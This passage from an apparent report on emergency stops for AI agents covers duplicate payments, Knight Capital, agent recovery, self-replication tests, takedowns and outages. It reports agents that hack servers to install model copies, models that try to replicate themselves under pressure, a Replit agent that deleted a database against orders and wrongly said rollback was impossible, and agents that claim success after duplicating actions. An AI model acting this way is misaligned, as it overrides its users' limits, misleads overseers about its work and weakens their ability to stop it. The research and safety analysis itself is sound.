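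A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. If someone kills the agent, other programs can use the records once the lease runs out, but any half-finished changes remain. Pausing the agent is riskier. If the lease lasts 30 seconds and an operator pauses the agent for a minute, another program can take over the records, and both may write to them when the agent resumes. The usual remedy is to number the leases and have the database reject any write that carries an old number.

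An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request, such as a payment. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the sender can safely repeat the request until an answer arrives. The key doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking with the service before resending a request can't guarantee that the request is carried out exactly once, unless the sender knows the longest possible delay. Suppose a payment request gets no answer and the bank shows no payment. The request may be lost, or it may still be on its way. The agent can't tell which, so if it would resend a lost request, it will also resend a delayed one. When the delayed original arrives, the supplier gets paid twice. An idempotency key prevents this by giving both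 requests the same label, so the bank carries out only one.

### Halting a run of 1,000 payments

Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 invoices when someone halts it. The bank has confirmed 400 payments, another 25 have been sent but not confirmed, and 575 are unsent. If the agent sends ten payments a second and the bank takes 2.5 seconds to confirm each one, about 10 × 2.5 = 25 payments will be awaiting confirmation at any moment.

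| How the operator restarts | Invoices paid twice | Invoices left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 1,000 again | 400 to 425 | None |
| Resume after the last confirmation | 0 to 25 | None |
| Skip the 25 doubtful payments and send the other 575 | None | 0 to 25 |
| Run all 1,000 again with the original idempotency keys, which the bank honours | None | None |

At an average of £800 per invoice, the blind rerun could overpay by £340,000. Resuming after the last confirmation limits the excess to £20,000 if the agent records each confirmation by invoice. If it saves only the highest confirmed invoice number and the bank's answers arrive out of order, the restarted agent will skip some invoices that the bank never paid.

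The keys work only if the rerun uses the same ones. A key built from the invoice number stays the same, but a key that includes the date or the run number will be new each time, and the bank will then pay up to 425 invoices twice. The bank also has to keep the old keys until the rerun. If it deletes them after a day and the investigation takes a week, the rerun could still pay invoices twice.

A category 1 stop that waited a few seconds for the outstanding replies would have avoided most of the doubt without causing extra payments, because the 25 requests had already been sent.

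All four methods assume that the company still wants to pay the invoices. If the operator halted the agent because the invoices were fraudulent, avoiding duplicates is the wrong aim. The 575 unsent payments are safe, the bank may be able to stop some of the 25, and the company has to recover the other 400 from people who may not want to return the money. Only an earlier stop, or a bank that holds payments for a while before releasing them, would have helped.

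### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that ran its order router, because a technician missed one. The eighth still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. A change in 2005 had disconnected the part of Power Peg that counted how many shares it had already traded, so it never stopped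 sending orders.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a faulty update, but new orders were still arriving with the flag set, so Power Peg began running on those servers as well.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. When the orders stopped, Knight had unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on them. Stopping the router kept the positions from growing but did not reverse the trades already made.

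Isolating the router from the market would have been a better first step than repairing it. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

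The market access rule already required brokers such as Knight to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Exchanges and brokers also use kill switches. A kill switch at the exchange can block a firm's new orders and cancel those still waiting, even if the firm's software has stopped responding. Some exchanges offer "cancel on disconnect", which cancels waiting orders when the firm's connection drops. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

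These controls don't reverse completed trades. Exchanges can cancel them under separate rules for clear errors, generally when the price was far from the market price. Cancelling a waiting order can also do harm, for example if a firm has just bought shares and was relying on that order to sell them before the price fell. A trading system may therefore be unsafe even when it has no open orders.

### Restarting agents after a failure

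Tools for building agents differ in what they do after an interruption. Khan (2026) tested five of them in *Resume Means Resume*, using scripted tasks and no AI model. After Khan killed its process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as done, but it did not do so after a pause for human approval. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation.

When several processes resumed the same paused approval at once, each usually carried out the approved action, so one human approval could release the same payment several times. Khan worked alone and has not yet released the test materials, but the results suggest that an operator should find out what the software does after a kill before relying on a kill to stop it.

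Models also have to handle requests that get no reply. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated business tasks twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the service carried out a request but its reply was lost. Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. On the tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the fault only 46.7 per cent of the time.

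Retrying alone duplicated an action in 53.3 per cent of trials. Sending idempotency keys lowered the rate only to 45.4 per cent, because just three of the twelve test tasks used services that recognised the keys. Those three tasks had no duplicates.

Li tested nine more recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56 per cent of runs. Using better models therefore helps with lost replies but does little about delayed requests.

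In a test where requests could take up to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking completed the action exactly once in 84 per cent of runs, taking 50 simulated minutes on average. With keys, the success rate was 92 per cent and the time about one minute. Agents also did better on services that offered no way to check, because they usually asked a human operator instead of trusting a misleading result.

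In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. Before a restart, an operator should therefore check the services' own records rather than ask the agent what it did.

Carrying on after a partial failure can cause harm other than duplicates. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes and the agent carried on. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 ended in harm that the agent never repaired. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated the rate at about one in four.

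Twenty of the 30 cases involved duplicates. In others, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled or ordered the wrong product. An idempotency key would not have prevented most of these errors, because the agent was doing the wrong thing for the first time. One small model accounted for more than half of the cases and few came from 2026 models, so the rate may be quite different for current agents. Nobody had deliberately stopped these agents, but an agent restarted after a deliberate stop begins from much the same position.

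### Undo systems for agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. The existing systems either reverse actions afterwards or hold them back until the task is complete.

*POLAR* describes STRATUS, a 2025 system of agents that repair cloud services. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions, and an undo agent reverses them if a repair increases the fault's measured severity. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, likens this safeguard to a rollback mechanism. A similar check might have caught Knight's mistaken repair, but it could not have reversed the trades.

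*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's context and the environment it controls to an earlier state. The system reads past results from a log instead of repeating the actions that produced them, so going back doesn't itself create duplicates.

Atomix carries out reversible actions at once and holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole group of actions can go ahead. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 30 simulated retail tasks, with a 30 per cent chance of a fault at each tool call. Atomix finished 57 per cent of the tasks cleanly, while most alternatives finished between 0 and 7 per cent. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the task finished 53 per cent, and 30 tasks are too few to tell whether Atomix is better than that method.

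Holding actions back made a clearer difference in another test, where Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) likewise collects outgoing actions in an outbox and checks the whole task before releasing them.

An outbox is probably the most useful of these ideas for an emergency stop, because the operator can halt the agent and discard everything it hasn't released. It works well for a batch of invoices, but not for a task in which the agent has to email a supplier and wait for a reply before continuing. It also depends on someone labelling the tools correctly. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that a widely used standard for connecting tools to models lets a tool's developer mark it as read-only or destructive, but that the standard also warns users not to trust such labels unless they trust the source.

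An agent might instead clean up after itself. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took a task an agent had completed, led the agent astray partway through and let it try to get back on course. To test the recovery, they replayed the remaining steps of the original run and checked whether the task still came out right. This can reveal a changed setting that doesn't show on the screen.

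Agents rarely recovered on their own. A separate procedure that specified which earlier state to restore raised the success rate more than tenfold. Weak recovery attempts sometimes made things worse, so an operator shouldn't routinely ask a halted agent to repair its own damage.

An agent's own account of a failure can be misleading. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it restored the data.

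## Copies and distributed systems: tests, recalls and takedowns

Revoking an agent's keys or rolling back its changes works only if the operator knows where the agent is running. That can be hard to know, because a working copy needs only the model weights, an agent program and a computer that can run both. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. So far, though, people have made nearly all the copies.

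### Who can stop which copies

| Situation | Who can stop the copies | Can anyone list them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Many instances under one operator | The operator | Yes, with good records and agents that can't start copies elsewhere |
| One model at several cloud providers | Each provider for its own copies, and the developer through its contracts | Only by combining every provider's list |
| Weights published for anyone to download | Each user, for their own copy | No |
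| Copies that no authorised party controls | The owner of each computer, or police with a court order | No, and the list may be growing |

If one company runs 3,000 instances on its own servers, a single command can end them all. Lockout depends on a complete list of energy sources, and the company can mostly produce the equivalent list because it started every instance and pays for every server, though it can still miss a forgotten test server or a process that an agent launched itself. Many companies aren't ready even for this easiest case. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79 per cent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

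Developers often sell a model both directly and through cloud companies, which run it in their own data centres. Each cloud company can stop its own copies but can't see the others. One worker's padlock on a lockbox is enough to keep a machine off, but shutting down a model requires every provider to act. If one misses the message, the model keeps running, so the developer needs a separate confirmation from each.

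A developer's stop can also be too broad. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer loses even this blunt control. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that attackers could download GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and run it on their own computers to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that nobody can patch weaknesses in such a model after release, because the defender no longer hosts it. A company that runs a downloaded model can lock out only its own copy.

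The hardest copy to shut down is one that no authorised party controls, such as stolen weights running on a rented server or an agent on a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there. The owner could switch the computer off but has no reason to. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Charlotte Wilson of Check Point told ITPro, speaking about AI in general.

### Why there is no voltmeter for copies

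Any electrical supply that drives a motor must reach the motor's terminals, where a voltmeter can detect it, but copies of a model have no common point where they can all be detected. A copy on a portable drive in a drawer draws no power and sends no messages, so a search can rule out copies only in the places it covered.

Even an excellent search is likely to miss at least one copy when there are many. Suppose a search has a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the rest. With ten copies, the chance of finding every one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. With 100 copies it is about 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004 per cent. Anyone who holds a missed copy may be able to make as many new ones as they want.

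A second search can help estimate how many copies the first one missed. Suppose the first search finds 80 copies and the second finds 60, of which 48 were already on the first list. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 80 × 60/48 = 100. Together they have found 92, so about eight remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. However, copies that someone has deliberately hidden will probably escape both searches, making the estimate too low.

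Running copies are easier to find than stored ones. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, list large file transfers, unusual load on graphics processors and network scanning as signs that an agent is copying itself. But ordinary AI work also involves moving large models and running them on graphics processors.

Verifying that an agent's access has been revoked is often more practical than verifying that no copies remain. A company can prove that its payment service rejects its billing agent's old key, even though it can't prove that no copy of the agent exists. This is enough if the danger lies in what the agent could do with the company's accounts, but not if it lies in what the model can do for anyone who runs it, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software.

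### How systems become hard to unplug

An AI system doesn't need to resist a shutdown for the shutdown to be difficult. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument under the name "un-unpluggability". It began as an answer to officials at Britain's Foreign Office, and it deliberately leaves aside whether an AI system would have a motive to avoid being switched off. It identifies six properties, any of which can make a system hard to stop:

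- **Rapidity.** The system gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility.** People don't notice its power, or the harm it is heading towards, until too late.
- **Robustness.** No single part brings the whole system down when it fails.
- **Dependence.** People rely on the system, so removing it hurts them and they oppose its removal.
- **Defence.** The system has weapons, hacking ability, propaganda or legal protection that can block or deter a shutdown.
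- **Expansionism.** The system copies itself or grows, so stopping one part leaves the rest spreading.

Systems are copied mainly to make them robust. Software engineers treat a "single point of failure" as a serious design fault, so they build services that keep running when a server is unplugged. The backups take over whether the power cut was accidental or deliberate.

According to the essay, it is unclear how to mitigate this. Machinery standards offer a partial answer, but only for copies the operator controls. They give the emergency stop priority over every other function, so it should also override the software that restarts failed instances.

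An agent may also add copies simply because its task calls for them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes one test in which agents must balance the load on a service, and another in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to free up resources. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested, when given access to a cluster of servers, tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. A human administrator might well start extra copies in the same position, but the new copies may not be on anyone's list.

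According to the essay, developers have commercial reasons to build systems that are fast, robust and widely used, while imperceptibility, defence and expansionism would probably come mostly from later systems that understand their own situation, although mistakes or malice could produce them sooner. The argument is useful because it doesn't depend on disputed claims about what AI systems want. But it lists mechanisms without giving probabilities, and the weight expansionism deserves depends on whether current models can spread.

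### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute uses RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to test skills an AI agent would need to replicate itself, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them.

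The institute tests simplified tasks separately, whereas real replication requires completing the whole sequence without detection. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would have only a 13 per cent chance of completing them all (0.6⁴). The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concluded that combining the abilities needed to escape control, over long periods and in the real world, was beyond current systems.

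In a May 2026 test, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade instructed an agent to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
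| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. Their scores therefore measure the ability to spread a model, which isn't quite self-replication. The Qwen agents did copy themselves. For open-weight models, the first column is probably the better guide to what a malicious user could achieve, because anyone can train away a model's refusals.

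In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the first machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt and with no further help. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9 per cent for the second copy in a chain and 6 per cent for the third. At 6 per cent, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce another, so a population of such agents would grow only if it had plenty of easy targets.

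The researchers acknowledge that their targets were easy. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and it stored login details where real servers rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack, so the study didn't test whether agents could find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, which is probably the main obstacle in practice. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". That objection has been weaker since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems, although an agent that breaks in must still copy itself and get the copy running to replicate.

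Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI than about AI acting on its own. This distinction matters a great deal for preventing self-replication but much less for stopping it. Regardless of who launched the first copy, shutting down one infected computer isn't enough if working copies exist elsewhere (Euronews, 2026).

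On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a newer study of whether small models could spread through household devices such as televisions and ovens. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

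Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the warning concerns cheap, freely available models. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with these, so independent researchers should check the forecast. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that the company has not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices, and that the number of copies might take days to double.

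Slow growth would give defenders time, but perhaps not enough. If copies double every three days when nobody interferes, each one produces about 0.23 new copies a day (ln 2 ÷ 3). The population shrinks only if defenders remove copies within about 4.3 days on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and most people never check their televisions for one. If removal took ten days on average, the number of copies would still double every 5.3 days.

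The evidence that models can replicate is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated this evidence "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. But the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, before the steepest improvements in Palisade's tests.

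### Does scarce hardware limit the copies?

A common reply is that capable models are too large to run just anywhere, and for the largest models this is a strong argument. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes. That takes at least 13 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, and their owner will probably notice if someone else is using them.

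Hardware is a much weaker barrier for the models that have already copied themselves in tests. Qwen3.5-122B has about 119 gigabytes of weights and runs on two H100 processors, which Air and colleagues say cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single older A100, at $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card, with some loss of quality. Anthropic ran a nine-billion-parameter model on eight of the nine types of hardware it tried, according to Gulf News.

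Models that can run almost anywhere do not currently copy themselves reliably, but that may change. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B never completed a copy, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 13 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones.

Scarce hardware also makes it harder to run a model, but not to store it. The 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B fit on a cheap portable drive and can be kept there until a suitable computer is available. Off-switches built into future data-centre chips would not affect processors already in people's homes.

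### Deletion orders and withdrawn weights

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. It also had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

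A sworn statement is sensible when a known company holds all the copies and has something to lose by lying. But it records only what the company believes, so an honest manager who has forgotten a backup will swear to something false.

When a company has passed on copies, the recipients need to delete theirs too. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, also about face recognition, required the company to direct third parties to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. A company can do this only if it knows who received copies.

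A developer that publishes its weights usually doesn't know where all the copies are. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released the model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and posted them again. Withdrawing a download page may still reduce the number of new copies, since in some of Palisade's runs the agent fetched the weights from a public site instead of copying them from its own machine. But like a tag, withdrawal depends on everyone who already has the file choosing to respect it.

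### What botnet takedowns can reach

The closest precedent for AI copies that no authorised person controls is the botnet, a large group of computers that criminals have infected with malware and control remotely. In August 2023, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had taken down the Qakbot botnet, which had infected more than 700,000 computers. Nobody had authority over all of these computers, so the FBI acted under a court order. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which then instructed the infected computers to download a program that uninstalled the malware.

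The uninstaller worked because Qakbot was built to accept commands from a server. An AI agent that carries its own weights doesn't need one, so seizing a server might not provide a way to reach any of its copies.

Gameover Zeus, a botnet that investigators disrupted in 2014, is a closer comparison because its infected computers passed instructions to one another. Investigators, again with court orders, cut the computers off from the criminals and redirected them to substitute servers. About a month later, the Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected computers were out of the criminals' control, but the number infected had fallen by only 31 per cent. Cutting off control removes much of the danger from ordinary malware, but a copied AI agent could carry on with its task without further instructions, so someone would have to clean up or disconnect every machine.

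Even a successful clean-up may not last. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI removed malware used by Chinese state hackers from hundreds of American home and office routers, most of them so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. It also changed the routers' settings to block reinfection, but an owner who restarted a router would undo the change and leave the router as vulnerable as before.

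## Outages and withdrawals: what happens to services that depend on an AI system

An operator who can reach every copy of an AI system may still hesitate to stop it because other services depend on it. Models sometimes go offline, usually because of technical faults and in one case because of a government order. Nobody shuts down a widely used model just to measure the damage, but these events give some idea of how much a deliberate shutdown would disrupt dependent services.

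### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5, the public version, used the same underlying model but added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems for blocking requests that might help an attacker.

Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models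 running.

Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. That is very slow for an emergency stop, though Anthropic may have spent much of the time deciding what to do. The error message included advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. A person can switch models in seconds, but a program with Fable's name written into its code keeps failing until someone changes the code.

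Access returned in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were to follow. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases, and government researchers had tested it. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged, conditional reopening.

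The Next Web reported that subscribers lost a model Anthropic had promised them at no extra cost until 22 June. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, gives a rough measure of what users did next. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of this traffic fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 per cent in the last week of June. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only 5 per cent, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). The later figure was more than a fifth higher than in the week before the release, so many users probably went back to Anthropic's other models.

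Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gained the most. The same analysis puts Z.ai's share at zero before the withdrawal and 6.7 per cent by the end of June, although the daily figures imply that it started at about 2 per cent. But GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June at a tenth of Fable's price, so it would have attracted users even without the withdrawal.

The research firm Forrester judged the direct losses to be limited because companies had only 72 hours to build on Fable 5. The withdrawal is therefore an example of stopping a model before many services depend on it. Stopping a model that companies had used for a year would probably cost much more.

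### Outages in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Grok failed first, at about 9:30 a.m. Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:58. All three were working again by 3:38 p.m.

IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* takes its figure from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints. Cursor, a coding tool, also had problems that morning even though it uses models from several companies. It blamed the failures of Grok and Claude.

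OpenAI blamed a routing error, and xAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* found no confirmed evidence that a shared supplier caused the failures. Users leaving one failed service may have overloaded the others, but none of the companies published a detailed explanation at the time.

An AI service can also become unavailable while the model is still working. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, so many people could not reach ChatGPT. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six. Many of Cloudflare's customers could not switch to another provider, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel relied on one of the services that had failed.

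Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions at 17 AI developers that lasted between an hour and a day and averaged 3.6 hours. Where the developer stated a cause, 27 per cent of the disruptions began at a cloud provider, but this share is uncertain because 95 per cent of the developers' status reports gave no cause.

### How people and firms coped

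Wu used these outages to test how automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain depend on AI. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to 67 per cent of normal, and two days later it was 66 per cent. Over four days, the shortfall was about 15 per cent, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 31 per cent.

The programs already in use kept trading at about their normal rate. They compete to respond within milliseconds, while a request to a large AI model can take several seconds, so the traders use AI to write their programs but not to make individual trades. Stopping the AI delayed some work but did not interrupt the running service. Wu's study is a single-author preprint, and the blockchain does not record which traders use AI. Even so, a company that wants to estimate the effects of a stop should first find out whether it uses AI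 to build its service or to run it.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Participants postponed tasks, gave some up, accepted rougher writing and sometimes worked overtime. One described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But some found colleagues gave better help than the AI had, and several felt the work was more their own.

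The study probably understates the disruption, because its participants were volunteers who knew when the models would go away and come back. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

Wu also cites more encouraging research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. The student, by contrast, had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. How much a stop disrupts people's work may therefore depend a lot on whether they learned the work or only delegated it.

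Ordinary outages are a poor guide to a long shutdown, because people who expect a service back within hours can wait. *Beyond Code* (2025) similarly criticizes research on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT for covering only the immediate aftermath.

Outages also rarely involve a system that anyone considers dangerous. Engineers try to restore the same model as fast as possible, and users go straight back to it. A dangerous system might resist being stopped, and afterward its operator might have to keep it off for months and recheck its earlier work. We can't learn from outages whether people would choose to stop a system in time, because nobody has to make that choice when a server fails.

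### A safe machine and an unsafe service

Under the EU AI Act, a stop button must let a high-risk system halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the law does not specify what counts as a safe state. People who depend on the system may be in danger after it halts, even if the system itself is safe.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous doses and drug combinations. Once someone stops the system, it can't approve a wrong dose, but patients still need their medicines. If the pharmacy holds back every unchecked prescription, patients miss doses, and if it dispenses them, some errors get through.

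The pharmacists can check prescriptions by hand, but more slowly. If 60 prescriptions arrive an hour and three pharmacists can each check 12, the backlog grows by 24 an hour. After a four-hour outage, 96 prescriptions are waiting. If the team can handle 80 an hour once the AI is back, clearing the backlog takes almost five more hours.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. The hospital could not let its backlog grow for that long, so it would need five pharmacists on duty instead of three. It would also need a rule about which prescriptions to check first. The hospital's safe state therefore includes trained staff and a working procedure, which must both be ready before anyone stops the AI.

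*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes a real case in which the engine running four trading agents could not carry out their normal exits for 13 days in August, after a deliberate configuration change. These exits included stop-losses, which sell a position once it has lost a set amount. The positions stayed open while prices moved sharply, and other processes eventually closed 30 of them.

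The affected trades happened to help at least two of the agents. Without them, one agent's trade returns would have summed to 29.6 percentage points instead of 37.0, and another's to -4.7 instead of 9.9. With different price movements, the same fault could have caused large losses. Before disabling a trading agent, its operator should therefore close its positions or give another system control of the stop-losses.

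### How dependence delays a stop

The more people rely on a system, the more evidence an operator will want before stopping it. Suppose a stop would prevent £100 million of harm if the system is dangerous, and would cost its users £1 million either way. On expected costs alone, the operator should stop the system once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. If more services come to rely on it and a stop would cost £20 million, the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

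If each new warning sign doubles the odds of danger, an operator who initially puts the chance of danger at 1 per cent has to wait for five more signs before stopping the system. A backup that cut the cost of stopping to £3 million would reduce this to two. The wait might be reasonable on these figures, but the harm could happen before the fifth sign appears.

In practice, operators may wait even longer to stop a system, because users complain immediately and nobody can point to the accident that the stop prevented. A company that sells access to the system also loses revenue during the stop.

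Anthropic's response to the June order illustrates the pressure against stopping. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company complied but argued that a narrow flaw should not lead to the withdrawal of a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people. That objection may be fair when the evidence for a stop is thin. But wider use also increases the harm a model could do, so the number of users alone is not enough to decide whether to stop it.

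Dependence also seems to be growing. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Claude drew almost no Downdetector complaints in early 2025 but 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the increase came from instability, but adoption also grew rapidly. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards.

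Services' dependence on a dangerous AI system is not a reason to leave it running without protection. Even OSHA's lockout exemption for essential services, which allows work on live pipelines, requires a proven safe way of doing that work.

### Fallback models and their shared faults

Under a proposal called "safe fallback," regulators would require AI providers to plan how to take a model offline in each important use without seriously disrupting the work it supports. Users would switch temporarily to a weaker but more trustworthy model, or to a system without AI. The proposal's main precedent is the requirement for hospitals to have backup power. Software teams do something similar when they undo a faulty update.

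Suppose a provider receives credible reports that a model guarding companies' networks is helping to plan an attack on those networks. Under the proposal, the provider would warn its customers and immediately redirect their requests to an older model, with instructions adapted for it. The customers would put human security experts on call. Both would have tested these steps beforehand.

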